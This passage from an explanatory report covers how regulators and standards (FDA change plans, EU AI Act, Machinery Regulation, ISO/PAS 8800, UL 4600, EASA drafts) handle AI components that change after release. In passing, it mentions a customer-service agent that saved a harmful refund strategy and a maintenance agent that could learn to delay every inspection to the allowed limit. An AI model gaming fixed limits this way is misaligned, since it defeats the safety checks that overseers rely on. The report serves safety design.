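| Sensitivity | How much does the output change when the input changes slightly? |
| Data completeness | Do the data cover all valid inputs? |

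This difference matters for components that change often. A company that retrains with the same procedure could reuse much of its evidence about the procedure, but would have to measure the six characteristics again for every version. The measurements are more work, but the school-bus and freeway cases show that a company can follow its update process and still release a repair that fails. An agent that changed weekly would need both a stable procedure and measurements that a program can repeat. Under the FAA's present approach, each change that the issue paper didn't cover could also require another negotiation, which is hardly possible every week.

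### Approving a plan of changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires medical device manufacturers to make a new submission before a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since the end of 2022, US law has allowed them to include a predetermined change control plan in an earlier submission. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes listed in it without another submission.

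In its guidance for devices with AI, the FDA asks for a three-part plan. The last column of the table below applies each part to a hypothetical program that warns nurses when a patient is getting worse.

| Part | What the manufacturer describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes it intends to make | Retrain twice a year on new records to reduce false alarms |
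| Modification protocol | How it will collect data, retrain, test and release, and what result it must reach | On records the developers have never seen, the new version must miss no more patients than the old one |
| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change and of all changes together | Fewer false alarms for adults could mean more missed cases among children |

The changes must also keep the device within its intended use. For example, a manufacturer could plan to reduce a warning program's false alarms, but not to make the program adjust a patient's drugs.

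With such a plan, the regulator approves a procedure and doesn't examine each version before release. A weakness in the test then affects every later release. For example, if the hidden records contain no children, the program can get worse for children with each twice-yearly update and still pass the test.

The EU's AI Act has a similar rule in Article 43(4). A high-risk AI system needs a new conformity assessment, a formal check against the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification". For systems that continue to learn after release, changes do not count as substantial if the provider specified them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. Article 15(4) also requires developers of such systems to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of biased outputs influencing later inputs. This covers loops like the one in which the maintenance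 agent books fewer inspections and so receives fewer fault reports.

Who approves the plan depends on the use. For AI safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, the provider carries out the assessment itself, so "approved in advance" can mean that a company approved its own plan. Article 43(4) also doesn't extend to aircraft, because EASA bases its proposed rules on the technical requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act, and Article 43 is in Section 5.

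A plan for the maintenance agent would have to specify what may change each week. "Add the operating hours of new pumps" is specific enough to test, but "save whatever strategies work" is too open-ended because nobody can list those strategies beforehand. The customer-service agent's harmful habit of giving refunds began when it saved such a strategy as a note. A planned replacement of the language model would be even harder to describe, since the new model may behave differently on any task.

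The plan would also need a stricter test than a single release does, because every release gives an unsafe version another chance to pass. Suppose an agent is unsafe if it makes dangerous errors in more than 1% of tasks. For a single release, about 300 tasks without a dangerous error would be enough to rule this out at 95% confidence. To keep the same confidence over a year of weekly releases, the plant would need a test that passes an unsafe version only about once in 1,000 times. That takes about 690 new tasks a week, all without a dangerous error. The plant would then reject about half of its good updates, even if their dangerous-error rate was only 0.1%. Quarterly changes would require much less testing than weekly ones.

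### Allowing change only within fixed limits

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires an independent body to take part in assessing safety components that have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" and use machine learning to perform a safety function. The manufacturer can't simply declare that they comply. It is debatable whether this requirement covers a model that the manufacturer froze before sale, since such a model evolved only during development.

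In its risk assessment, the manufacturer must cover hazards from the way it intends the machine's behaviour to evolve. The manufacturer also sets the limits of the safety functions. After that, neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazardous situation, including during a learning phase. The machine must stay within its defined task and movement space, record data on its safety-related decisions, and allow people to correct it at any time.

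These requirements limit the effects of learning without requiring anyone to predict what the machine will learn. The database rule for the maintenance agent works the same way, because the database enforces its limits of 90 days and 100 °C no matter how the agent's notes change. If the agent did count as part of a machine's safety function, keeping such limits outside the agent's control would be the natural way to comply.

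Fixed limits do not prevent all harm. The agent could learn to postpone every inspection to the ninetieth day, and the database would accept each request. A new type of pump could make the 100 °C limit unsafe even if the agent had learned nothing.

### Monitoring and approving each new version

Clause 14 of ISO/PAS 8800, the automotive document on AI, covers the period after release. The manufacturer plans which data to collect from cars on the road, then uses that data to check whether the safety argument still holds. If it doesn't, the manufacturer can restrict the function or change the component, often by retraining it with the new data. After a change, the manufacturer has to repeat the affected safety work and approve the component again before sending it to customers.

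This approach suits open roads, where new objects and situations keep appearing. But it lets a weakness reach the public before anyone measures it, and it relies on each approval decision being sound. Waymo noticed its cars' problem with school buses, updated them and judged that they performed better than human drivers, but violations continued after the update. ISO doesn't prescribe how many school buses the cars needed to handle correctly.

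UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products, defines the monitoring more specifically. Product developers must write a safety case, a structured set of claims with evidence for each, and attach safety performance indicators to claims. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, and crossing the threshold is evidence that the claim is false. An ordinary performance figure, such as average journey time, isn't an indicator because no safety claim depends on it.

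Here is how indicators could have looked for some of the cases already described:

| Claim in the safety case | Indicator |
|---|---|
| The test operator watches the road | Phone use per 100 hours of reviewed cabin video |
| The driver gets enough warning of poor visibility | Share of warnings that come less than a chosen number of seconds before the driver must act |
| The car waits for school buses | Violations per 1,000 stopped buses |
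| Remote staff can answer the cars' requests | Longest wait for an answer each day |

Uber had data for the first indicator and knew of 18 violations, but still reduced the crew to one person. The method therefore also requires deciding in advance what happens when an indicator crosses its threshold. The developers also choose the thresholds, so a lenient one can leave a false claim uncorrected for years.

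Aviation authorities also want monitoring, even for frozen components. EASA (2026) advises authorities to ask how an applicant will detect worsening performance, changes in the data, cyber threats and misuse after deployment.

When an agent changes weekly, serious failures are too rare for the manager to judge a single version by them. The plant's 100 random pump inspections per quarter come to about eight a week and reveal a fault only about once every two and a half weeks. By the time the manager has seen five faults, the agent has changed 13 times. Tracking a more frequent event can reveal a problem sooner. If the agent requests 200 date changes a week and the database normally rejects 2% of them, the manager expects about four rejections. Twelve in one week would happen by chance less than once in 1,000 weeks and would justify restoring the previous week's version.

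Even this indicator only describes the version that ran last week, and it can't reveal bad decisions that the database accepts. The plant could run each new version alongside the old one for a week, recording the new version's choices without carrying them out. That would provide evidence about the new version before it can postpone an inspection. But the version would have to stay unchanged during the trial, so the agent could no longer use each week's notes immediately.

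### Which rules are still pending

Most of the documents that would settle these questions for learned components were unfinished in late 2026.

| Document | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| EASA's proposal NPA 2025-07 | Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA's responses were still to come in September |
| EASA's Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Published on 3 June 2026, with comments due by 12 August |
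| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft, with publication planned for 31 December 2026 |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440, Part 3 | Committee draft, with the comment period closed on 11 April 2026 |
| High-risk duties in the EU AI Act | Postponed to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 |

EASA published NPA 2025-07 on 10 November 2025. It would create general specifications for AI that assists people or works with them under their supervision. A second proposal will apply these specifications to individual parts of aviation, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. NPA 2025-07 covers supervised and unsupervised learning and leaves reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) and generative AI for later, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*.

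The drone website 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies* lists systems that learn online and systems whose failure could be catastrophic among the proposal's exclusions. If this second-hand summary is accurate, EASA is keeping its ban on learning in operation but may allow level B, which it initially excluded.

The Concept Paper goes further than the proposal but isn't binding. In Proposed Issue 03, EASA adds reinforcement learning and advanced automation, in which the human may be remote or absent. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), mefby's blog post about the opening chapters, describes two ideas that matter for changing systems. Developers could use off-the-shelf language models under strict limits on how critical the function is, and a system could gather experience in "shadow operations". Shadow operations resemble the maintenance agent's one-week trial,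 but neither idea permits an agent to rewrite its own memory in service.

SAE International and EUROCAE, two standards bodies, are writing ED-324/ARP6983 together. Their presentation to the FAA, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gives June 2026 as the planned publication date. A first ballot had produced about 1,800 comments. The draft covers only supervised models that do not adapt in operation, up to level C, and excludes information security. The later date in the table comes from *WG-114*, the page of EUROCAE's working group on AI. The group also plans to finish analyzing by 30 June 2027 what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning, so usable rules for that kind of learning will take longer.

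ISO/IEC lists a committee draft of TS 22440 that contains examples of application. Delays to this specification also affect general industry, because the draft third edition of IEC 61508 relies on TS 22440 for class II AI software.

The AI Act has been in force since August 2024, but in July 2026 the EU postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The duties now start in December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as safety components in energy supply, and in August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Until the relevant date, a plant in the EU that wants to let its agent change every week can follow Article 43(4) voluntarily, but the Act doesn't require it to write down the changes in advance.
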